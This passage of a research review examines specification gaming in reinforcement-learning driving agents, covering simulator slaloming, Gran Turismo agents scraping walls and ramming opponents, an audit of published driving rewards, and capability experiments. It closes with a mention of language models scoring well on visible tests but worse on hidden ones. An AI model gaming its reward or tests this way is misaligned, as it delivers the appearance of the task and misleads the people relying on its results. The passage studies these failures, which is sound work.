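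Sivashangaran and colleagues trace agents' habit of steering only at the two extremes to the way a simulator advances in separate steps. Between steps, the front wheels can jump from one steering limit to the other. In a real car, the steering motor needs time to turn the wheels, the car's weight has to shift from side to side, and the tyres resist being dragged sideways. If a simulator leaves these effects out, an agent can produce the effect of a smaller steering angle by switching between the limits. For example, three steps at full left for every one at full right average out to half left. On a physical car, the wheels lag behind the commands, so the averaging no longer works.

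Their repair is a penalty for exactly this movement:

rₜ = 5T² − 2 if the steering has just gone from one limit to the other, and 5T² otherwise

T is the throttle, from 0 to 1. At full throttle, the agent earns 5 points for a normal step and 3 for a step with a reversal. The PPO agent stopped incurring the penalty within the first 50,000 of its 20 million training steps. An agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards varied actions, took nearly 6 million steps to do the same.

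The penalty applies only if the product of two successive steering values, scaled from −1 to 1, is exactly −1. A swing from 99 per cent left to 99 per cent right gives −0.98 and goes unpenalised, so the agent could have kept weaving just inside the limits, but apparently it did not. The scale car took a right-angled corner at 1, 3 and 5 m/s without oscillating, and on three small test tracks its laps were about 12 per cent faster than a human driver's.

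Sivashangaran and colleagues call slaloming an exploit of the physics engine. They say that penalising it doesn't lengthen the simulated laps, and argue from this that slaloming doesn't make the car faster. If so, it earned no extra reward either. Under the test that Knox and colleagues proposed, a slaloming drive and a smooth one would tie, so the reward would not favour the smooth one, which works on a real car. This is a flaw in the simulation, but a milder one than a loophole that raises the return.

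The paper also has no run without the oscillation penalty, so it does not show directly whether the penalty changes lap times or stops the slaloming. Its ablations, which each change one part of the reward, vary the throttle term and add a penalty for crashing. The table gives average lap times in seconds on the training track and two unfamiliar ones.

| Reward, all with the oscillation penalty | Training track | New track 1 | New track 2 |
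|---|---|---|---|
| Squared throttle | 52.33 | 33.53 | 23.61 |
| Unsquared throttle | 52.90 | 34.67 | 25.11 |
| Squared throttle, −1 for a crash | 53.63 | 37.53 (one lap only) | no lap completed |

The paper concludes that a crash penalty makes the agent timid, but the size of the effect is hard to explain. A crash ends the episode, so with a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 points per step, the agent already loses up to 500 points of future reward, and a one-point penalty on top of that should hardly matter. Since the paper reports only one selected policy for each reward, ordinary variation between training runs may explain much of the difference.

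*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives better evidence, from a different simulator, that fast driving does not need violent steering. Fuchs, Song and colleagues limited how far their agent could turn the wheels per frame to what a person can manage with a physical steering wheel, so going from lock to lock took over half a second. They found that the limit made no significant difference to lap times.

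### Scraping along the wall instead of braking

Fuchs and colleagues wanted the same Gran Turismo agent to achieve the shortest possible lap time. Lap times arrive too rarely to learn from, so they rewarded progress along the track's centre line at every step. Agents trained on this reward alone earned it in sharp bends by grinding along the walls until the track straightened out, instead of braking.

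Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to discounting. Braking slows the car immediately, but its benefit, a faster exit from the bend, comes seconds later. Their discount factor was about 0.98 at ten steps per second, so a reward one second away keeps 82 per cent of its weight and a reward five seconds away keeps 36 per cent. The following invented example compares the metres covered in each second by a car that brakes for a bend and one that scrapes round it. Afterwards both drive at the same speed.

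| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 225 | 127.5 |
| Scrapes | 50 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 210 | 134.0 |

The car that brakes ends up 15 metres ahead, but the car that scrapes the wall earns a higher discounted return. A designer who added up the points without discounting them would not notice the problem with this reward.

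Two later papers suggest that hitting walls may save time. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says its wall penalty stops the agent from learning to save time by hitting a wall. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) says agents could use walls to change direction quickly. If they are right, the flaw lies in the simulated walls, and a longer horizon would not help. Lap times from agents trained without the penalty would show whether they are right, but Fuchs and colleagues don't report any.

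They first added a fixed penalty for touching a wall. Depending on the penalty's size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, the same stalling seen in CARLA. They then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, so contact at 200 km/h incurs 100 times the penalty of contact at 20 km/h.

The next table shows why this works better. It uses the paper's coefficient of 0.0005. The paper does not give units, so the table assumes metres per second for speed and metres for progress.

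| Points per step while scraping a wall | At 10 m/s | At 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| With a fixed penalty of 1.25 | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| With the speed-squared penalty | 0.95 | 3.75 |

A fixed penalty for touching a wall and a penalty proportional to speed squared reduce a fast car's reward by the same amount. But early in training an agent is slow and touches walls constantly, so under the fixed penalty it would get more reward by staying still. Under the speed-squared penalty, it still earns nearly a full point per metre and can keep learning. The final agent lapped one track in 1:15.913, compared with 1:16.062 for the fastest of more than 52,000 human players.

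### GT Sophy and the other cars

Fuchs and colleagues trained their agent to drive laps without opponents. Sony AI then built GT Sophy to race against people, as Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). The researchers, quoted in AIwire (2022), said they rewarded it for progress and penalized it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction.

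The off-course penalty is necessary because a reward for progress along the centre line encourages short cuts. If the reward is one point per metre and a car drives 30 metres across the grass to skip 200 metres of track, it earns 200 points in the time it would otherwise have earned about 30. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, which follows Wurman and colleagues in its reward design, bases the penalty on the time spent off the track multiplied by the car's speed. The penalty therefore depends on how far the car drives off the track, however fast it crosses. In the example, it would have to exceed about 5.7 points per metre to make the short cut worse than staying on the track.

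Collisions with opponents were a harder problem. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to penalise them. The first penalised every collision, whoever caused it, so the agent braked near other cars or gave way to them. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained an agent with very large penalties. It pulled off to the side, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round alone.

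They next tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to judge fault, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards, the human referees who punish bad driving in races. With every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised.

Sony AI doesn't publish the rules or describe the contacts they missed. But if a rule always blamed the car behind, for example, an agent could swerve in front of a rival, let the rival hit it, and keep its place without a penalty.

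Just over a week before GT Sophy's first event against top human drivers, in July 2021, the agents raced against strong players at Polyphony Digital, which makes the game. They rammed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The players warned that stewards would throw such agents out of the event. In the remaining week, the researchers switched to a sum of up to three penalties:

- a small one for any contact with another car
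- one for running into the back of a car, proportional to the square of the difference in speed
- on the fastest track only, one for contact that was probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight

Sony AI credits the first of these penalties with preventing loopholes, but it only discourages them. An agent now loses a little reward for a shove that the other two penalties miss, and it still comes out ahead if the place it wins is worth more. A larger penalty would have brought back the timid driving. The researchers also changed other training settings that week and chose the best-behaved agents from a new batch, so the new penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

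### Why it lost in July and won in October

At the July event, four copies of GT Sophy lost to four leading human players by 86 points to 70. According to the magazine report *Sony’s racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)*, the agents were sometimes too aggressive and sometimes too timid, and penalties for dangerous driving were a key reason they lost.

Sony AI's own figures suggest that penalties mattered less. The agents received two collision infractions and a warning, and the humans received one infraction. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) reports that the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh in the last race, which carried double points. The published scores imply that a normal race awarded 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to eighth place, so the agents led 40 to 38 before the last race and lost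 it 30 to 48.

Sony AI found three faults in that race, none of which involved ramming:

1. One car spun off because it changed policies in the middle of a bend. Each agent had a fast policy for driving alone and a more cautious one for traffic, and the cautious one could not handle the speed it inherited.
2. The agents drove too slowly when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead. They had seldom met this situation in training and relied too much on an input that only indicated whether any car was within 75 metres.
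3. One agent braked as a human driver overtook it. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind, so it had hardly ever practised being overtaken.

Sony AI attributes the last two faults to gaps in the agents' experience, although the faults resemble the timidity that the early collision penalty had caused. The repairs fit Sony AI's explanation. For the October rematch, the researchers merged the two policies into one larger network, removed the misleading input, added practice at catching up and trained against better opponents. Apart from some further tuning of settings, they list no change to the reward. GT Sophy won the rematch 104 to 52.

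In a separate experiment, the choice of training opponents also affected how agents raced. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not very competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents had the best results for both collisions and competitiveness. A collision penalty tuned against one set of opponents may therefore be too weak or too strong against another.

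### Gaming or a disputed rule?

The ramming before the July event was specification gaming. The researchers wanted an agent that avoided collisions a steward would blame on it, but it learned to cause some that their rules did not catch. Experienced players also agreed that the driving was unacceptable, and the test for loopholes depends on such agreement. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) says the agents crashed into opponents on purpose, but the evidence shows only that ramming helped them and went unpunished.

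The hard driving at the event itself is a less clear case of specification gaming. Takuma Miyazono, one of the human drivers, told the magazine that GT Sophy went into corners so aggressively that it pushed people off the track. But the stewards, whose judgement the reward was meant to imitate, penalised the agents only slightly more than the humans. In *Peeking Under the Hood of GT Sophy* (2022), Sony AI explains that the game does not fully enforce the rules of racing and leaves etiquette to the stewards.

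People who know Gran Turismo well often disagree about what good racing is. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked ten of them to compare pairs of trained agents and choose the one that better followed the instruction to win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. Two people judging the same pair agreed 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the agents may have been almost equally good, but for about one pair in five, no reward could have matched both judges.

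Reward functions differ in how they define the edge of the track. Emily Jones, another professional who raced against GT Sophy, noticed that it often dropped a wheel onto the grass before a bend. The off-course penalty in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* applies only when at least three tyres are outside the limits, so it would allow this move. The GT Sophy reward that Ma and colleagues describe penalises even a single tyre. Whether an agent with one wheel on the grass is breaking a rule therefore depends on the reward, and calling the move gaming would add no information.

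### Rewards written by a language model

GT Sophy's current reward has eight terms, which experts adjusted over years. Ma and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work in Gran Turismo 7. They gave GPT-4o the one-sentence instruction above and a description of the data available from the game. GPT-4o then wrote ten candidate reward functions in code. A filter kept the five that best matched earlier judgements, and the researchers trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1 compared the agents using video and driving data and picked the best. One of the researchers commented on that agent's driving, and the language model used the comments to write the next ten candidates. The process ran for four rounds.

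The finished agents started last in four-lap races against 19 built-in drivers. Ma and colleagues measured each agent's contact with other cars. They also measured its time off the track, because some agents gained places by taking illegal short cuts. They counted an agent as finishing last if it did worse on either measure than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method, ten attempts each | Clean enough to count | Finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
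|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates per round, human comments | 10 | 3 |
| One candidate per round, human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Ten candidates per round, comments from a language model | 3 | 1 |

Without human comments, seven of the ten final agents failed the check. Ma and colleagues think this was mostly because the agents spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track. Both language models are now old, so newer ones might do better on their own. The check is also fairly lenient because it includes only the middle half of each agent's races, ranked by performance, so it could miss an occasional very dirty race.

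All 200 reward functions from the most successful method contained terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, so forgetting to penalise bad driving is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The weights given to the terms also mattered. In one test, the researchers adjusted the weights of a poor reward until its values correlated almost perfectly with those of a good one, then trained a new agent on it. The agent finished higher than before but collided more. This fits the theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a high correlation guarantees little once the agent drives very differently from the cars used to measure the correlation.

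Ma and colleagues also used their system to produce agents that raced in reverse and agents that drifted as much as possible. The developers intended this behavior, so it was not specification gaming, though someone watching a car drive backwards around the track might suspect a flaw in the reward. Exploiting a known glitch is not specification gaming either if the developer set that as the agent's goal.

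### Good racing in a game, a defect in a model

Whether a trick counts as a fault also depends on what the simulator is for. To a player trying to win at Gran Turismo, the game's physics are the real conditions of the race. If scraping a wall were the quickest way round a bend and the stewards allowed it, a good player would do it. Jones described GT Sophy's way of skidding into bends as "like a controlled crash", and Miyazono has tried to copy some of its racing lines.

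A game update can change these conditions, and for a player neither the old version nor the new one is wrong. In April 2020, an update to Gran Turismo Sport changed how one of the cars in the study by Fuchs and colleagues handled. On the new version, with different tyres, the best human lap fell from 1:16.062 to 1:14.775 and the agent's from 1:15.913 to 1:14.686.

A simulator predicts how a real car will behave, so a trick that works only because the prediction is wrong has no value to someone who wants to put the agent in a real car. Slaloming failed on hardware for this reason. Scraping a wall would be worse, because it slows a simulated car somewhat but could wreck a real one.

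However, an agent that fails in new conditions wasn't necessarily exploiting an error in the simulator. When Fuchs and colleagues reduced the tyres' grip without retraining their agent, it entered the three sharpest bends too fast and ran into the outer edge. It had learned how much grip the original tyres had, as any good driver would, and needed practice on the new ones. Slaloming is different because the agent relied on wheels that turn instantly, which no real car has.

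## What an audit of published driving rewards found

Most of the cases described so far came to light because someone noticed and reported odd behaviour. Knox and colleagues instead checked reward functions that other researchers had published for flaws, whether or not an agent had ever misbehaved under them.

The audit covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published from 2017 to 2020. Thirteen were all the auditors could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. The auditors arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study. They needed to write to the researchers for missing details because only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

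### Points for driving in a certain way

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, two arguably did and four did not. The shaped rewards gave or deducted points to encourage behaviour such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping the steering straight and not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but there are exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

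Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, or discussed whether the shaping left the best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based form does. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018), also described a harmful effect. Its agent earned less for its speed the further it was from the middle of the track, so it kept to the middle instead of taking the fastest line through bends. This is the only learned loophole that Knox and colleagues point to in the driving papers.

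The count of 13 includes some reward shaping that probably did little harm. The 2017 CARLA reward is counted because it deducts points when the car overlaps the opposite lane. As with the sidewalk, the car gets those points back when it returns to its own lane, so the term hardly changes which policy is best and does little to keep the car out of oncoming traffic.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

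One of the audit's checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that every stakeholder would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward should give it the higher return.

They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards; in the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible. They ignored discounting, assumed good driving up to the moment of the crash, and used a 1-kilometre route when a paper gave no better information. The car that crashed got the higher return under seven of the nine rewards.

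The two exceptions were a reward for crossing intersections with a blocked view (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2018) and one for driving through crowds, in *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019). The table lists them below two of the seven rewards that failed.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Complete drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
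| Isele and colleagues | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | about −2,342 | −31 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the audit prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and so does the audit's own next step.)

In the first row, the car earns 500 points for covering 500 metres and 3 for gaining speed. When it crashes, it loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. In the second row, it loses 1 point for crashing, as much as it earns in a tenth of a second of good driving.

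These rewards do not encourage an agent to crash on purpose, because a complete drive earns about twice as much as half of one. A crash mainly forfeits the reward for the remaining distance, which shrinks as the car nears its goal. Under the 2017 CARLA reward, a crash 10 metres from the destination loses the agent about 12 points out of 1,003, so the agent has little reason to be careful at the end of a drive. No agent in the audit is known to have exploited this. It is a flaw in the formula, like the sidewalk short cut that loses no points overall under the same reward.

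Part of the problem comes from rewarding agents in proportion to distance travelled. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and another that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A reward for progress alone gives both the same average return, though the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### How much risk a reward tolerates

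The two rewards that passed this check can still favour very dangerous driving. To find out how dangerous, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. This is the probability p of completing the drive at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(complete) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(complete) − G(crash))

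Suppose a complete drive is worth 10 points, parking 0 and a halfway crash −5. The break-even completion rate, p, is then 5/15, or one third. An agent that completes more than a third of its drives earns more on average by driving than by staying parked, even if it crashes halfway through the rest.

A second formula converts p into the distance driven per collision:

distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

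The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed drives per crash, here one half. The 0.5 is added because the car covers half the route before it crashes. The sum is one route length per collision, so on a 1-kilometre route this reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once per kilometre.

For the reward by Isele and colleagues, p is 0.83. The route across the intersection is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is one collision per 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.96 on a 40-metre route, or one collision per 1.02 km. The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because even an agent that crashes halfway through every drive earns more than a parked car.

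For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- to 17-year-olds in the United States crash. They multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions for drivers of that age by 37, an estimate of the added risk at an illegal blood alcohol level, and got roughly one collision per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as that. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, favoured driving at about 2,000 times that collision rate.

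The comparison with human crash rates is rough because police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count, and the LeTS-Drive car moved through crowds at little more than walking pace. One of the nine tasks was also a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by road-safety standards. But these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to bring the crash rate allowed under even the strictest reward down to that of drunk teenage drivers.

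The indifference point also depends on the penalty for staying parked, so a designer can change how much risk the agent will accept without changing the collision penalty. LeTS-Drive deducts 0.1 points per step, and the audit assumes that a parked car incurs this penalty for 120 seconds, which gives the −120 in the table. If the limit were 60 seconds, a parked car would lose only 60 points and the indifference point would rise to about 3.2 km per collision. If the car could decline the trip without penalty, driving would never be worthwhile, since even a complete drive returns −31.

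### The case for a light collision penalty

The obvious fix is a heavier penalty for crashing. The next table shows how heavy it would have to be on a 1-kilometre route where a complete drive earns 1,000 points and parking earns nothing. For each collision rate, the table gives the return from a crash halfway along the route that would make driving and parking equally good for the agent.

| Agent's collision rate | Return from a halfway crash |
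|---|---|
| One per km | −500 |
| One per 10 km | −9,500 |
| One per 100 km | −99,500 |
| One per 2,000 km | −1,999,500 |

To hold an agent to the drunk teenager's crash rate, the 2017 CARLA reward would have to return about minus two million points for a crash halfway through a trip, instead of 501. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their agent for 10 million steps, which cover 10,000 km at 36 km/h. An agent that met this standard would crash only five times over that distance.

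An agent early in training crashes far more often, so under such a heavy penalty it would stop driving, as some CARLA agents did under much milder rewards. The best argument for a light penalty is that an agent has to drive, and crash, to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from a policy that already drives well enough to be trained with the true penalty, which they might get by imitating human drivers. Developers can also start with a small collision penalty and increase it to its true weight during training. In the table, an agent that crashes once per kilometre still has a reason to drive if a halfway crash returns −400, and one that has improved to once per 100 km still has a reason to drive at −90,000. Starting with a smaller penalty is a form of shaping, and because the penalty reaches its true weight before training ends, the best policy under the final reward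 is the one the designer wanted.

They also object to using a light penalty permanently. How strongly a given penalty discourages driving depends on the agent's skill, so a weight that suits a beginner is too lenient for an expert. The true reward describes the task, so in their view it should not change with the agent's skill.

The argument is convincing, but Knox and colleagues did not test either reply and list the experiment as future work. A growing penalty could easily grow too fast. If a halfway crash already returns −9,500 and the agent still crashes every 5 km, it gets more reward by parking, and a parked agent gets no practice. The developer would have to keep measuring the collision rate, which becomes harder as collisions become rare. At one collision per 2,000 km, they are about 2 million steps apart.

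The newer CaRL reward also fails the crash-or-park check. Completing a route earns 100 points and a collision deducts 1, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and one that stays parked scores 0. The small deduction keeps agents early in training from staying parked, but it also means the reward does not reflect an acceptable level of risk on a real road.

Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true weight by expressing everything in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. At that value, a completed trip worth $10 to everyone involved is worth making only if the risk of a death is below about one in 1.2 million. Injuries, damage and delays would also need prices, some of which are harder to agree on.

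### What tuning removes before publication

Although many of the formulas had flaws, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour described in the papers. They suspect that designers find such loopholes during development and adjust the reward until the loopholes disappear. Eight of the research teams told them how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team wrote down a sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

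If most teams work that way, published papers are a poor guide to how often agents game their rewards. A team might discard three rewards because the car circled, stalled or crawled, and then publish the fourth, which produced acceptable driving. GT Sophy's rammings are public because Sony AI chose to write about the week in which it changed the penalties. If it had published only the finished reward, readers would have seen sensible penalties for contact and no sign that earlier versions had failed.

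Tuning is less likely to remove a loophole that makes driving worse without ruining it, because the designer may not notice the problem or may attribute the poor driving to the agent's lack of skill. Designers may therefore fix the most obvious loopholes before publication and leave subtle ones unrecognised in the published reward.

One of the audited rewards seems to contain a loophole that the audit does not discuss. In *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020), Wang and colleagues reward the agent for its distance from other vehicles, added up over time. On an empty road, this reward comes to 7.5 points per second. The agent also receives 100 points on arrival, and it can lower its own desired speed. The audit's figures for a 1-kilometre route give the following returns.

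| | 60 km/h | Just over 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to arrive | 60 s | nearly 360 s |
| Points for distance from other vehicles | 450 | nearly 2,700 |
| Points for arrival | 100 | 100 |
| Approximate return | 550 | 2,800 |

The slow drive earns about five times as much, and it still earns nearly twice as much with the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per one-second step. An agent could gain by taking as long as the time limit allows, like the invented car that crawled to collect points for lane position. Knox and colleagues do not mention any agent that learned to do this, and the incentive would be weaker in traffic. The flaw remains theoretical, and a designer could miss it if the agent happened to learn to drive at a normal speed.

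A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error also fits it to one algorithm, one set of roads and usually short training runs, and others then use it elsewhere. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the trial versions, which would give it time to find loopholes that the trial versions did not find. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used to tune it. Similarly, which of two CARLA rewards looked better depended on the mini-batch size.

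Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping rewards if they keep them separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward when they learn from an agent's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted. The second use may be hard to distinguish from ordinary tuning, especially if a paper presents only the final formula.

### How two collections check their cases

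Because papers seldom describe discarded rewards, much of the evidence about gaming comes from collections of examples. The best known is a list that Victoria Krakovna started in 2018. Anyone can submit an example through an online form, and Krakovna edits the summaries and decides whether each submission fits the definition of specification gaming. This review excludes behaviour that is merely strange or unskilled, but it doesn't establish that the event happened as described.

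*Specification Gaming Examples*, the copy of this list mentioned earlier, has more than 50 entries. Most name the people who did the work, link to an original source and credit whoever supplied the example, but the sources vary a lot in quality. One entry describes a robot that was rewarded for staying on a track and learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns. It cites a 2004 paper by Peter Vamplew, who also supplied the example. Another describes a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back. Its source is a Twitter post by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, which reached the list through a blog. The post is a plausible first-hand account, but it gives no numbers and readers cannot check it.

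An entry's summary can also be wrong even when its source is good. The bicycle entry puts the circles in the wrong place, though readers can correct the mistake by following its link to the 1998 paper. For the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the list includes a warning that an apparent bug may be an intended feature.

Dharna and colleagues were more careful in *AI Finds A Way*. They published a call for stories and approached some researchers directly. In the call, they asked people who knew of a case only second-hand to suggest someone who could give a first-hand account. The ten accounts that are not new come from published papers, posts and interviews, and the collection gives the source of each. Dharna and colleagues also set direct quotations apart from the editors' text and promised contributors a chance to read the paper before its final publication.

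First-hand accounts are much better evidence than rumours, but they still rely on what researchers remember and believe about their own experiments. In one of the new accounts, a program that was meant to set fair tests for two simulated robots gave one robot easier tests and the other harder ones. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished between the robots. They may have observed the behaviour correctly but explained it wrongly, and the collection makes this uncertainty clear.

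Neither collection can show how common gaming is, because both leave out training runs in which nothing unusual happened and few entries state how many agents were trained. Dharna and colleagues also asked for behaviour that surprised its creators. Stalled cars are unlikely to qualify, since driving researchers often expect them and write penalties for them in advance. None of the 12 cases in their collection's chapter on reward hacking involves a road vehicle. The closest is the CoastRunners boat, for which the chapter quotes OpenAI's 2016 post and adds no measurements.

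How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the list is used to support. A long list is useful against the idea that designers can simply close each loophole as it appears, and that argument would still hold if several of the 50 entries were wrong. But only a handful of the entries are about vehicles, so anyone drawing conclusions about driving has to check each of those entries against its original source.

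### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not filled the gap. Jaeger and colleagues describe in some detail agents that waited at green lights and stalled, and Ma and colleagues mention Gran Turismo agents that took illegal short cuts. But the three recent papers mentioned earlier that penalise stalling, including *D'BEAST*, report no gaming of any kind. Their agents may never have gamed the reward, or the researchers may have fixed the problem and thought it not worth mentioning.

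These few papers are not a representative sample, but the two that describe gaming are both about reward design, where a failed reward is a result worth reporting. A team testing a new kind of camera input or a better way to handle uncertainty has little reason to write about a reward it discarded.

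## What changes when agents have more possible actions

Giving a driving agent another action, such as reversing or choosing its own lane, cannot lower the highest proxy return it can earn, because the agent can always choose not to use the new action. But a different policy may now earn the highest return, and that policy can be better or worse for the designer than the old one.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow truck for a minute. The proxy is the number of metres the car covers, but the designer also cares about safety. All the numbers are invented.

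| Option | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 300 | 300 |
| Overtake in the next lane | 500 | 480 |
| Overtake on the hard shoulder | 600 | −200 |

An agent that maximises the proxy then behaves as follows.

| Options available | Agent's choice | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 300 | 300 |
| Stay, next lane | Next lane | 500 | 480 |
| Stay, hard shoulder | Hard shoulder | 600 | −200 |
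| All three | Hard shoulder | 600 | −200 |

Letting a car that could only stay behind the truck use the next lane raises the true value by 180. Letting it use the hard shoulder as well lowers the true value by 680. If the car could already use the hard shoulder, opening the next lane changes nothing, because the agent never uses that lane. So whether an extra action does harm depends on the reward and on what else the agent can do. Other road users can also add options, since a racing agent can ram another car only if there is one on the track.

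All this assumes that the agent finds the best policy under the proxy. A real agent with more actions has more to learn, and it may end up with a lower proxy return than it would with fewer actions.

### Do more capable agents game more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose traffic agents blocked the ramp, ran the best-known experiments on this question. They used four environments: the Flow traffic simulator, a pandemic in which the agent sets the social-distancing rules, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these environments. The pandemic reward, for instance, left out the political damage from restrictions, and the insulin reward included the risk to the patient's health but not the cost of treatment. Training on five of the nine rewards led to reward hacking.

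They then varied four things that make an agent more capable.

| What they increased | Environment | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network | Several, including traffic | Rose | Fell, sometimes abruptly |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Share of the population tested for infection | Pandemic | Roughly constant | Fell slightly |

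Network sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The pandemic experiment covers the quality of observations, because more testing gives the agent less noisy data on the outbreak.

Only the experiment on precision changed which actions the agent had. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1 m/s², a car can choose −1, 0 or 1. With a step of 0.5, it keeps those choices and gains −0.5 and 0.5. The best attainable proxy return therefore cannot fall when the step is halved. Their agents' proxy return barely changed, but the true return fell. This is a weaker pattern than the truck example, where the agent prefers the harmful option because it scores higher. Here the agents seem to have moved between policies that had about the same proxy score but different effects on commutes. Finer precision probably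 didn't make blocking the ramp possible, since a car can also brake to a halt in coarse steps.

A larger network has the same actions as a small one but can use them in more complicated ways. The abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues call phase transitions appeared with larger networks. The invented merge example from earlier shows how one can arise. Merging gives a mean speed of 18 m/s and a mean commute of 56 seconds, while a well-executed blockade gives 20 m/s and 92 seconds. Suppose a small network executes the blockade badly, perhaps because it also stops cars on the highway, and gets only 14 m/s from it, while a medium-sized network gets 17 and a large one 20. Only the large network then gets a higher mean speed from the blockade than from merging.

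| Network | Merging | Blockade | Better under the proxy | Mean commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 m/s | 14 m/s | Merging | 56 s |
| Medium | 18 m/s | 17 m/s | Merging | 56 s |
| Large | 18 m/s | 20 m/s | Blockade | 92 s |

The network gets steadily better at the blockade, but commute times don't show this until the blockade scores higher than merging. The mean commute then rises by almost two thirds, while the proxy improves by a ninth. A designer who tested only the small and medium networks would have had no warning of the longer commutes.

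### Later tests of the same idea

Laidlaw and colleagues reproduced reward hacking in the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments, but they did not repeat the experiments on capability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the environments of Pan and colleagues to benchmark a method for correcting rewards. There is therefore good evidence that flawed rewards lead to hacking in these environments, but the finding about precision of action comes from one experiment in one simulator, with a network of fixed size.

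Work on programs that write software has found the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (2026) gives language models a specification and a set of visible tests, then grades the finished program on hidden tests of uses that the specification implies. It measures reward hacking as the gap between the two scores. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller, though even the strongest had some gap.

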